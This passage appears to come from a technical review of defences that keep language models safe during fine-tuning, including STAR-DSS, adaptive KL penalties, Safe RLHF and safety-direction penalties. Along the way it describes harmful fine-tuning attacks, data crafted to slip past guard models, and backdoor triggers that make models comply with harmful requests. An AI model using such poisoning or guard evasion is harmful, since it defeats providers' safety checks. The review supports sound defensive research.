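Even a constraint that holds on all 5,000 examples doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) similarly objects that limits on expected harm provide no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy them. It proposes constraints that must hold with a stated confidence. The chance constraint sets a tolerated share of failures, but it doesn't provide a confidence level that the trained model will stay within that share.

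### The cost of an extra backward pass

Correcting a step requires a safety gradient as well as a task gradient. This takes another forward pass through the model to compute the safety loss and another backward pass to compute its gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab timed several methods on Qwen-3.5-4B with one GPU and batches of ten.

| Method | Time per step | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 137 ms | 14.5 GB |
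| Lisa | 139 ms | 14.8 GB |
| Chance-constrained method | 282 ms | 16.7 GB |
| SafeGrad | 335 ms | 26.1 GB |
| AsFT | 526 ms | 16.1 GB |

The chance-constrained method roughly doubles the time per step. Lisa adds almost no time because each of its steps uses either safety data or task data. SafeGrad needs the most memory because it runs the reference model during training. The chance-constrained method needs only the reference model's log-probability of the safe answer for each safety example, which a provider can compute once in advance.

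Yi and colleagues measured a larger overhead for SafeGrad, which used 27.7 gigabyte-hours (memory multiplied by time), compared with 7.3 for plain fine-tuning. They recommend a lighter version for providers with limited hardware. It trains on written refusals, needs no reference model and used 14.4 gigabyte-hours, but with 20% harmful data its harmful score was 11.7, compared with 4.4 for standard SafeGrad.

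The amount of computation also depends on how many safety examples each step uses. Zhang and colleagues use one safety example alongside 64 task examples and estimate that the extra computation is marginal. Entesari and Fazlyab use ten of each, which should double the computation. A smaller safety batch would reduce this, but it would make their estimate of the constraint even noisier.

To reduce the computation, they propose a primal-dual variant that adds the constraint to the task loss as a penalty, so one backward pass can handle both losses. It adjusts the penalty's weight during training, raising it when the model violates the constraint. The variant weakens the guarantee for each step, because the weight responds only after a violation.

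On Qwen-3.5-4B, the lighter variant's harmful score was about the same as the full method's on SST-2 (0.311 compared with 0.317), somewhat worse on AG News (0.346 compared with 0.324), and clearly worse on GSM8K (0.380 compared with 0.303). Task accuracy differed by less than two points on every dataset. But the full method's accuracy on GSM8K was only 0.140 in this test, about the same as Safe LoRA's in the main comparison, so its advantage in learning the task doesn't appear in every run.

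Entesari and Fazlyab expect the variant to run about as fast as training with an ordinary penalty, but they publish no timings. It can avoid the overhead of a separate pass, but it still has to process the safety examples at every step.

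## Using a guard model to decide what is learned

Another group of methods uses the customer's own data rather than separate safety examples. These methods train as usual on text that seems safe and keep the model close to the reference on text that seems risky, so they need a way to tell the two apart.

### Holding the first few tokens in place

The simplest rule uses only a token's position in the response. Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed it in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), after observing that harmful fine-tuning weakens safety mainly by changing the first few tokens. A response usually continues as it begins, with a refusal after "I can't" or compliance after "Sure, here is".

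Goel and colleagues, who used this method as a baseline, give its loss as

$$L = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

The fraction compares the probability of the customer's token $y_t$ under the model in training with its probability under the reference. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the constraint is at position $t$. The published schedule sets $\beta_t$ to 0.2 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

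At the start of training, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the loss pushes as hard as ordinary fine-tuning. The push weakens as the customer's token becomes more likely than it was under the reference. Once the token is $r$ times as likely, $2/(1+r^{\beta_t})$ of the push remains. At $r = 10$, that is about 2% with $\beta_t = 2$ and 89% with $\beta_t = 0.1$. The push never reverses, so the loss slows drift at the protected positions but does not undo it.

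The method needs a reference model but no safety examples or guard model. In Goel and colleagues' test with 300 harmful examples, the models complied with 4.3% to 14.0% of harmful requests, instead of nearly all of them.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, got much less consistent results with the token-wise constraint. They report the share of responses that GPT-4o judged safe. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 95.4% after training on wholly harmful data with the constraint, but Llama-3.2-1B scored only 51.5%. With maths data that were 5% harmful, the smaller model scored 1.0% with the constraint and 4.2% with plain fine-tuning, and its maths accuracy was 12.4% with the constraint and 33.0% without it. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the same constraint gave better maths accuracy than plain fine-tuning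 on all five models.

Peng, Chen and colleagues suspect that the schedule has to be tuned for each model. This is plausible because they took the settings from the original code, but they didn't try other schedules on the smaller model. The schedule also barely constrains tokens after the fifth, so it offers little protection when the harmful part of a response comes later.

### Filtering out whole examples

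A guard model can judge what a response contains, wherever it appears. The obvious way to use one is to drop every training example it flags and train on the rest. Peng, Chen and colleagues call this rejection sampling and treat it as a baseline, although it beat several more complicated defences in their tests.

The method's success depends on how many harmful examples the guard misses. On a wholly harmful dataset, IBM's Granite Guardian-3.1-2B missed 3%, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 79.2% on AdvBench after training on the examples it missed. With Llama Guard-3-8B, which missed 18%, the score fell to 56.4%. So larger guards aren't necessarily better, and a few missed examples can do a lot of damage, as the ten-example attacks of 2023 suggested.

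Filtering also wastes information. A guard that rates one example 51% safe and another 99% safe passes both, and the model being fine-tuned learns equally from each. If a long response contains one dangerous paragraph, the filter has to keep or discard the whole thing.

### STAR-DSS: scoring a response as it unfolds

STAR-DSS, the method that Peng, Chen and colleagues propose, keeps every example but changes how the model learns from each part. (STAR stands for "safety trajectory assessment of response", and DSS for "dynamic safety shaping".) It divides a response into short chunks, of five words in the main experiments. After each chunk, the guard reads the prompt and the response so far, and the method compares the raw scores $z$ that the guard gives to "safe" and "unsafe" as its verdict:

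$$v_k = \sigma\left(z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

The result $v_k$ lies between 0 for clearly unsafe and 1 for clearly safe. It then sets the balance between two losses for every token in chunk $k$:

$$L = \sum_k \sum_{t \in k} \Big[\, v_k\, L_{\text{CE}}(t) + (1 - v_k)\,\lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)_t \Big]$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and $\lambda$, which was 0.5 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the KL penalty.

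Suppose a customer's example responds to a request to break into a database with a refusal, then instructions, then another refusal. The guard might score these three chunks 0.95, 0.10 and 0.50. Suppose also that each chunk contains a choice between two tokens, and that the reference gives the customer's token a probability of 0.1. Plain fine-tuning would push this probability towards 1. The last column shows where it would settle if training fully minimized the STAR-DSS loss for that token.

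| Chunk | Guard's score | Weight on customer's token | Weight on KL term | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.025 | almost 1 |
| Instructions | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Second refusal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

The model learns the first refusal almost as in plain fine-tuning. It learns little from the instructions, although the harmful token still becomes more than twice as likely because the guard's score isn't quite zero. It learns the second refusal only partly, since the score covers the whole response up to that point, including the instructions. Later text can't raise an earlier chunk's score.

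STAR-DSS doesn't need safety examples, but it still depends on outside supervision. It relies on the guard for safety judgments and on the reference model for the behaviour to return to. Other methods use a guard's judgments as rewards in reinforcement learning, whereas STAR-DSS uses them only to weight the loss.

### How well it works

Peng, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on customer data that was either mostly harmful or mixed, with and without safety examples from the provider. The table gives the share of AdvBench responses judged safe, which was 90.2% for the original model. The mixed set with safety examples had nine parts maths to one part harmful data and one part safety data.

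| Method | All harmful | Maths, 5% harmful | All harmful, plus safety examples | Maths, harmful data and safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.3 | 4.2 | – | – |
| Safe LoRA | 3.9 | 6.9 | 61.4 | 97.1 |
| Token-wise constraint | 51.5 | 1.0 | 98.9 | 77.5 |
| Safe Instruct | – | – | 68.7 | 89.5 |
| Lisa | – | – | 87.1 | 96.5 |
| Filtering by guard | 79.2 | 55.2 | 99.2 | 94.2 |
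| STAR-DSS | 89.4 | 95.0 | 99.6 | 97.5 |

After fine-tuning on entirely harmful data without safety examples, the STAR-DSS model scored within a point of the original model. The published 20.41% advantage over filtering is the average of two relative gains. In percentage points, the advantage was 10.2 on AdvBench and 15.8 on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful instructions.

A wholly harmful dataset contains nothing worth learning, so a provider could reject the job and keep the model's original safety score of 90.2%. The maths data with 5% harmful examples are a better test because the model has to learn the maths without learning the harmful behaviour. On these data, STAR-DSS scored 95.0% for safety and 36.4% for maths accuracy, compared with 55.2% and 34.7% for filtering.

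The filter's poor result on the maths data is surprising. If the guard missed 3% of the harmful examples, only about one in 600 of the remaining examples was harmful. Those few examples may have been enough to weaken the refusals, or the maths data may have weakened them. But STAR-DSS trained on the same maths data without this loss of safety.

A likely explanation is that filtering deletes the harmful examples it catches, while STAR-DSS in effect turns the customer's harmful prompts into safety examples, with answers supplied by the reference model. At the first response token, the model has read only the harmful prompt, so the KL term preserves the reference model's tendency to refuse it.

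The last two columns support this explanation. Once the provider adds its own safety examples, filtering scores within about three points of STAR-DSS on the mixed data and within half a point on the harmful data. Its maths accuracy is 35.6%, compared with 35.1% for STAR-DSS and 16.7% for Lisa. A provider that already has a safety dataset could therefore get most of the benefit of STAR-DSS from an ordinary filter, at least on this small model.

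STAR-DSS also worked on five other models of up to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B became safer after training on entirely harmful data, as its AdvBench score rose from 73.7% to 86.2%. Keeping the model close to the reference model can't easily explain that improvement. The model may have learned from parts of the data that the guard rated safe, but the experiments don't establish this.

### How much depends on the guard

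The continuous score makes STAR-DSS less sensitive to the choice of guard than filtering is. The table shows AdvBench safety after training on entirely harmful data.

| Guard | Harmful examples missed | STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 89.4% |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-8B | 3% | 85.6% |
| Llama Guard-3-1B | 15% | 87.9% |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 18% | 90.2% |

Peng, Chen and colleagues write that safety follows the guard's miss rate, and that STAR-DSS loses only 3.84% with a worse guard while filtering loses 22.88%. But the 3.84% is the difference between the two Granite guards, which have the same miss rate. The filter's loss should be compared with the change in STAR-DSS between Granite Guardian-3.1-2B and Llama Guard-3-8B, where STAR-DSS improved slightly. These four results show no harm to STAR-DSS from a higher miss rate, which is more favorable to the method than the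 published comparison.

The miss rate is based on a guard's verdicts on finished responses, so it may be the wrong measure for a method that scores unfinished ones. A guard can give low scores to most chunks of a harmful response and still pass the complete response.

Deliberately manipulated text raises the guards' miss rates, in one case from 3% to 34%. After training on such data, the model's safety score on AdvBench was 14.8% with filtering and 84.6% with STAR-DSS. This is good evidence for scoring in chunks. However, an attacker who knows about STAR-DSS could design data against it, and the published attacks mostly target simpler defences.

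### What the harmfulness bound guarantees

Peng, Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how harmful the trained model can become:

$$\text{Harm}(\pi_\theta) \le \text{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}} + \delta(M)$$

$\text{Harm}$ is the probability of a harmful response. The second term depends on $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$, the average KL divergence between the two models over whole responses. The last term, $\delta(M)$, is the guard's worst-case miss rate on harmful chunks of length $M$.

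The worst-case rate, $\delta(M)$, is far less favourable than the 3% average. It is the highest probability, over all possible harmful chunks, that the guard rates a chunk safe. The guard in these experiments always gives the same text the same score, so this probability is either 0 or 1 for each chunk. If the guard rates even one possible harmful chunk safe, $\delta(M)$ is 1, and the bound allows up to 100% of responses to be harmful.

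The proof doesn't need this term. One of its intermediate steps shows that harm can't exceed the reference model's harm plus $\sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}}$, whatever the guard does. The guarantee therefore depends on whether training keeps the divergence small.

$\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ has to be very small for the bound to be useful. In the earlier example, where the probability of "Sure" rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the divergence was about 0.51. The square-root term in the published bound is then about 1.01, so the bound again allows any amount of harm. A tighter version in the appendix would allow an increase of about 0.5, which is closer to the actual increase of 0.4. $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ also sums the divergence over every token in a response, so small changes at many tokens can make the bound useless too.

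A second result is supposed to show that the loss controls this divergence:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{KL}} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{\lambda\,(1 - v_{\max})}$$

Here $v_{\max}$ is the highest score the guard gives to any chunk. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a highest score of 0.9, the divergence can be up to 20 times the average loss. At 0.99 it can be up to 200 times the loss, and the limit disappears as the score approaches 1. A single chunk that the guard rates completely safe removes the guarantee, even if the KL term works well on the others.

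Another weakness of the derivation is that it treats two different divergences as equal. The training loss measures divergence on the customer's responses, while $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ measures it on responses that the trained model writes itself. A model can stay close to the reference on one set of texts and diverge from it on the other, especially if the customer's prompts are about maths and the prompts that matter for safety are about weapons.

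### Harmless data get almost no constraint

The same problem appears in practice when a customer uploads ordinary data. On the GSM8K maths problems, the guard's average score stayed near 1 throughout the response. At a score of 0.99, the ordinary loss has a weight of 0.99 and the KL term 0.005, a ratio of 198 to 1. STAR-DSS is then practically the same as plain fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data such as Alpaca and Dolly can weaken refusals, so the guard could be right about every example and the model could still become less safe. A more accurate guard wouldn't solve this, because it would score the data even closer to 1.

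Peng, Chen and colleagues didn't test this case in their maths experiments, since both datasets also contained harmful examples. The KL term acted on those examples, and this may also have protected the model from the effects of the maths data. Without them, STAR-DSS would lose that protection, so a customer with 5% harmful data might get a safer model than one with none.

Wang and colleagues propose scoring what an example does to the weights instead of what it says. In their Dolly experiment, the drift along the danger direction came with almost no movement along a separate safety direction. They therefore compute the small update $\Delta W_m$ that a single example $z$ would cause in each trained part $m$ of the model, and compare it with both directions:

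$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\ \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle$$

A high score means that training on the example moves the model towards the dangerous version more than towards the safe one. Dividing by the size of the update matters because examples with short responses otherwise tend to score higher, even when they don't do more damage.

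Such a score could in principle replace the guard's score as the weight on the KL term. It would need a gradient for every example and would still depend on outside supervision. Wang and colleagues found the safety direction by training on about 10,000 human preference comparisons, and the danger directions by training on harmful examples.

### What the scoring costs

A filter runs the guard once per example, but STAR-DSS runs it once per chunk. A 200-word response split into five-word chunks needs 40 evaluations. Peng, Chen and colleagues timed the scoring of 100 examples on a machine with eight A40 GPUs, and the table scales their results up to 100,000 examples.

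| Guard and data | 1 word per chunk | 5 words | 10 words | 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B guard, maths | 20 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 2B guard, harmful data | 32 hours | 7 hours | 6.5 hours | 6 hours |
| 8B guard, maths | 56 hours | 11 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 8B guard, harmful data | 77 hours | 23 hours | 17 hours | 15 hours |

The 23-hour figure is based on a measured rate of 1.38 minutes per 100 examples and corresponds to 184 GPU-hours. That is a lot of compute for a step before training begins. But the smaller Granite guard took less than a third of the time and protected the model slightly better, so a provider has little reason to use the larger one.

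Larger chunks save time but somewhat reduce safety. On manipulated data, the HEx-PHI score was 73.6% with single-word chunks, 70.6% with five words and 65.2% with fifteen. The AdvBench score fell less, from 82.9% with five words to 81.5% with fifteen.

Peng, Chen and colleagues reply that the scores don't have to slow training. They depend only on the data and the guard, so a provider can compute them once, store them, and reuse them in every training pass and for every model it trains on that dataset. For large or continuous streams of data, the guard can score the next batch while the model trains on the current one.

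Storing the scores helps when someone trains repeatedly on the same data, but it helps less for a service whose customers each upload a new dataset and train once. Running the guard alongside training reduces the waiting time, but the provider still has to pay for the same amount of computation, and training has to wait if the guard is slower.

### Setting the penalty by a risk score

Goel and colleagues avoid chunk-by-chunk scoring. Their adaptive regularization uses one risk score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 for each example or batch, and the score sets the strength of a KL penalty:

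$$L = (1 - \beta_t)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta_t\,L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = 0.1 + 0.8\,s_t$$

At the lowest risk, the task loss has nine times the weight of the penalty, and at the highest risk the ratio is reversed. The penalty's weight never falls below 0.1, which is a useful difference from STAR-DSS because even data that look perfectly safe remain under some constraint.

The risk score can come from an external judge or a probe. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, grades responses from 1 to 5. A grade of 3 becomes a risk of 0.5, which gives both losses equal weight. The probe is a simple linear classifier that reads the reference model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has generated any text.

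The probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 90% of the time. It reads the model's own activations but still depends on outside supervision, because Goel and colleagues trained it on labelled data. Their full dataset has 11,332 examples in 12 categories, about half of them harmful. They got the refusals from an aligned model and the harmful answers from a jailbroken one.

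The low attack success rates in their main test are weak evidence that adapting the penalty helps, because all the training data were harmful. A good risk score would stay high throughout, and $\beta_t$ would hardly change. A fixed weight of 0.9 did about as well, with attack success rates of 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% for the adaptive version. The judge and the probe also gave nearly identical results, as any two signals would if both rated all the data as dangerous.

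The models also appear to have been trained on the same 300 prompts used to measure their safety, which would favour a penalty that preserves the reference model's behaviour on those prompts. However, results on other benchmarks are reassuring. Across five benchmarks, including HEx-PHI, an average of 6.5% of responses were harmful with adaptive regularization, compared with 8.9% with the token-wise constraint and 62.9% with plain fine-tuning.

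Mixed data are a better test of an adaptive penalty. Goel and colleagues added between 1% and 9% harmful examples to Alpaca. Attack success was 63% to 95% with plain fine-tuning and 1% to 9% with their method, and answer quality stayed about the same. But for three of the five models, the published rates for their method and the token-wise constraint differ by exactly 4.00 points in 14 of 15 cases. Separate measurements would hardly ever produce that pattern, so someone should check these figures before relying on them.

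Adaptive regularization and STAR-DSS also protected against backdoors, where the training data teach a model to comply with harmful requests only if the prompt contains a secret phrase. After plain fine-tuning, four of Goel and colleagues' models complied with 90% to 95% of harmful requests that contained the phrase. Adaptive regularization reduced this to between 4% and 18%. With STAR-DSS, Llama-3.2-1B gave safe responses to 98.9% of AdvBench requests, compared with 38.1% after plain fine-tuning.

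### A direct test on harmless maths data

Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on GSM8K with no harmful examples, the case where risk scores should help least. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | Token-wise constraint | Adaptive regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 29.0% | 22.3% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 12.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
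| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 10.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 14.3% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 14.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |

The method prevented most of the damage to the two Llama models, about a third of the damage to Phi, and little of the damage to the Qwen models. The minimum penalty probably provided most of this protection, because a correct risk score for a maths problem is close to zero. A higher minimum might protect Phi and Qwen better but would also limit what they can learn from the customer's data.

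In this experiment, a stronger pull towards the reference might even have improved maths performance, because four of the five models solved fewer problems after fine-tuning than before. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, fell from 89.2% to 74.1% with plain fine-tuning and to 78.5% with adaptive regularization.

Using a judge made training 17.5% slower, while the probe added almost no time. A second copy of the model roughly doubled peak memory, but storing the reference model's outputs in advance reduced the increase to between 5% and 25%. Storing them is practical for 300 examples, which Goel and colleagues estimate take up to 74 gigabytes, but 100,000 examples at the same length and precision would need about 25 terabytes. STAR-DSS's guard scores take up hardly any space because there is only one per chunk, but its KL term also needs the reference model's outputs.

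The paper is unclear about when the judge scores outputs. In one passage, it grades the outputs of both the reference model and the model in training just before each update. In another, it computes all risk scores once before training starts. Scores computed before training can't reflect later changes in the model. Scores computed during training could, but on a harmless dataset the judge would only see answers to maths problems, which stay harmless even if the model has stopped refusing dangerous requests. To detect that change, the provider has to give the model some harmful prompts during training.

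## Cost models and stronger teachers in reward-based and reasoning training

Most of the methods so far train a model to copy answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and learns from the scores they receive. The provider can include harmful prompts to see whether the model still refuses them, but something has to score each answer for safety. Safe RLHF, from 2023, gets these scores from a model trained on human judgments of harm and sets an explicit limit on the average score.

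### Separate labels for help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people choosing the better of two answers. This choice is awkward when one answer is more helpful and the other is safer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for each quality.

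The workers agreed with each other somewhat more often under this scheme, on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when a single ranking had to cover both. But the scheme needs a lot of labels. Each prompt had three to six answers, giving three to 15 pairs to compare on each criterion. Dai and colleagues also collected new labels in each of three training rounds, because the answers came from the model being trained.

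The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$. The harm rankings and the safe/unsafe labels train a cost model $C$, with the loss

$$L_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_w) - C(y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w C(y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l C(y_l))\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The sign $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled harmless. The first term only ranks answers by cost, so adding 10 to every cost wouldn't change it. The second term pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below. A limit on cost needs that zero point, which rankings alone don't provide.

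### How the multiplier rises and falls

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so Dai and colleagues limit the average:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. (Some later papers, such as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), write the limit as $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$, where a larger $d$ makes it looser.) To solve the problem, they add the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

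$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

$J_R$ is the expected reward. With $\lambda$ fixed, this would be an ordinary penalty. Instead, training alternates between updating the model and updating $\lambda$, which rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that handle images as well as text, gives an explicit rule:

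$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast the multiplier moves, and the logarithm keeps it positive.

Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request with instructions (reward 3, cost 2) or with a refusal (reward 0.5, cost −1). Training favours the answer with the higher value of $R - \lambda C$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the instructions get 1.4 and the refusal gets 1.3, so the model gives the instructions. If $d = 0$ and all prompts are like this one, $J_C$ is then 2. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first update is

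$$\ln \lambda_1 = \ln 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 2 \approx -0.063, \qquad \lambda_1 \approx 0.94$$

The refusal now gets 1.44 and the instructions 1.12, so the model learns to refuse and $J_C$ falls to −1. The second update is

$$\ln \lambda_2 = -0.063 - 0.1 \times 0.94 \times 1 \approx -0.157, \qquad \lambda_2 \approx 0.85$$

The refusal still scores higher, 1.35 to 1.29. But after one more update like this, $\lambda$ would be about 0.78 and the instructions would score higher again. The multiplier therefore tends to stay near the value at which the model just meets the limit.

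The related *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also divides the training loss by $1 + \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.94$, this gives the reward a weight of about 0.52 and the cost about 0.48. A rising multiplier therefore shifts the balance towards safety without making the whole update larger.

### What three rounds of Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of Safe RLHF to a version of LLaMA-7B trained on Alpaca instructions. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In human comparisons, the model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which corresponds to beating the original about 89% and 80% of the time on those measures.

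As in the Safe Instruct experiments, the starting model rarely refused requests, so the result is more about teaching safety than protecting it. The evaluation set also included a tenth of the attack prompts the researchers wrote in each round, so part of the test closely resembled the training data.

To compare the changing multiplier with fixed penalties, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than the changing multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4. A finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the gap, but a provider would have to repeat that search for every new setting.

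The limit is only as accurate as the cost model, which correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round. Its accuracy was about 85% in the next two rounds, after the researchers had added their attack prompts. Dai and colleagues also list the expense of human feedback among the method's limitations.

### Later versions of the cost constraint

Dai and colleagues call their method the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. *BeaverTails* (2023), by some of the same researchers, used the same changing multiplier three months earlier, but it refers readers to the Safe RLHF paper for the details.

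Much of the later work tries to strengthen the constraint or make it easier to apply. A limit on average cost can still allow a few very harmful answers, as it can when applied to stored safety examples. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that address this weakness. HC-RLHF is the high-confidence approach mentioned earlier, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

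Even with these changes, training still requires judgments about harm. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), for example, replaces the reinforcement learning step but still needs a reward function and a cost function. To constrain a new kind of harm, someone has to obtain labels for it first.

### Reasoning can weaken refusal

A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Reasoning often makes models somewhat less safe, although developers might hope that a model would use its trace to notice dangerous requests.

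Some of the clearest evidence comes from Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes on the same weights. The table shows the share of final answers that an automated judge marked as unsafe.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
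| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase for the 8B model narrowly misses statistical significance. The differences are larger, between 5 and 13 points, if unsafe traces also count. They should count for an open model, because the user can usually read the trace, and a final refusal doesn't remove instructions the model has already written.

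This experiment changes how a model answers without changing its training. To study training, Latif and colleagues compared two branches of OLMo 3 7B, a model with published training stages. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the final reasoning branch gave unsafe answers 7.6% of the time and the ordinary branch 3.9%. Both were much safer than the raw model, which gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The two branches also differ in their data and objectives, so reasoning alone may not explain the gap between them.

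Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned aligned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless problems in maths, code and general reasoning, with long traces. The share of harmful responses on HEx-PHI rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model. This loss of safety didn't appear in a Qwen2.5 14B model with its reasoning intact, in a Gemma or a Ministral model, or in Qwen2.5-3B when it was trained on a different maths dataset. Reasoning data, like other harmless data, are thus a risk to safety in some combinations of model and dataset.

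### Penalizing movement along a safety direction

Zhu and colleagues propose a constraint for this problem. They take 520 harmful prompts and pair each with a standard refusal and with a compliant answer. They run both versions through the original model and subtract the average activation for compliance from the average for refusal. After scaling to length 1, the difference at layer $\ell$ is the safety direction $\hat S_\ell$. During fine-tuning, they measure how far the activation $h$ has moved along it and add the squared distance to the loss:

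$$d_\ell = (h_{\text{new},\ell} - h_{\text{original},\ell}) \cdot \hat S_\ell, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^2$$

$M$ is the set of layers under the penalty, and $\gamma$ was 0.5. If $\hat S$ is (1, 0) and training moves an activation by (−2, 3), then $d$ is −2 and the layer contributes 4 to the sum. The movement of 3 in the other direction adds nothing. ProCon also penalizes drift along a refusal direction, but it measures the drift at every token of the customer's answers, while Zhu and colleagues measure it at the last one.

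| Measure | 3B: original | Plain | With penalty | 7B: original | Plain | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HEx-PHI | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Science questions, GPQA | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| Competition maths, AIME 2024 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 15.0% |

The penalty brought harm back to the original level or slightly below. It's harder to tell whether the penalty lets a model learn to reason, because plain fine-tuning hardly improved reasoning here. GPQA questions have four options, so the 3B model's 25.9% is about chance. The 7B model became safer partly because it used long reasoning less often, which undoes some of what the training was meant to teach.

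Choosing the layers also took some trial and error. Penalizing five layers was enough for the 7B model. In the 3B model, penalizing seven layers removed the drift in those layers, but it persisted in later ones and the model stayed unsafe, so Zhu and colleagues extended the penalty to 14 layers. This is a small example of the redundant-parameters objection, that training can bypass a constraint that covers too little of the model. They also used HEx-PHI prompts to choose the layers, so the HEx-PHI scores may be somewhat inflated, but safety scores on a separate multiple-choice test also recovered.

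The paper's explanation of why the penalty works is less well supported. It reports that prompts with more movement away from safety lost more safety, with correlations of 0.475 and 0.277. Under its definitions, however, positive correlations would suggest the opposite, so the paper probably contains a sign error.

The method relies on 520 pairs of answers, which are outside supervision, and its formula needs the original model's activations. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless say that it uses no safety training data and no reference policy. It doesn't train on refusals, and it needs no new human labelling because the prompts come from a public benchmark and the refusals from a template.

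### Learning safe reasoning from a teacher

More often, developers first train a model to reason and then repair its safety. One way to repair it is distillation, in which a stronger reasoning model receives harmful prompts and writes a reasoning trace that considers the danger, followed by a refusal. The developer filters these responses and trains the weaker model to reproduce them. STAR-1, a well-known dataset of this kind, has 1,000 examples distilled from the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

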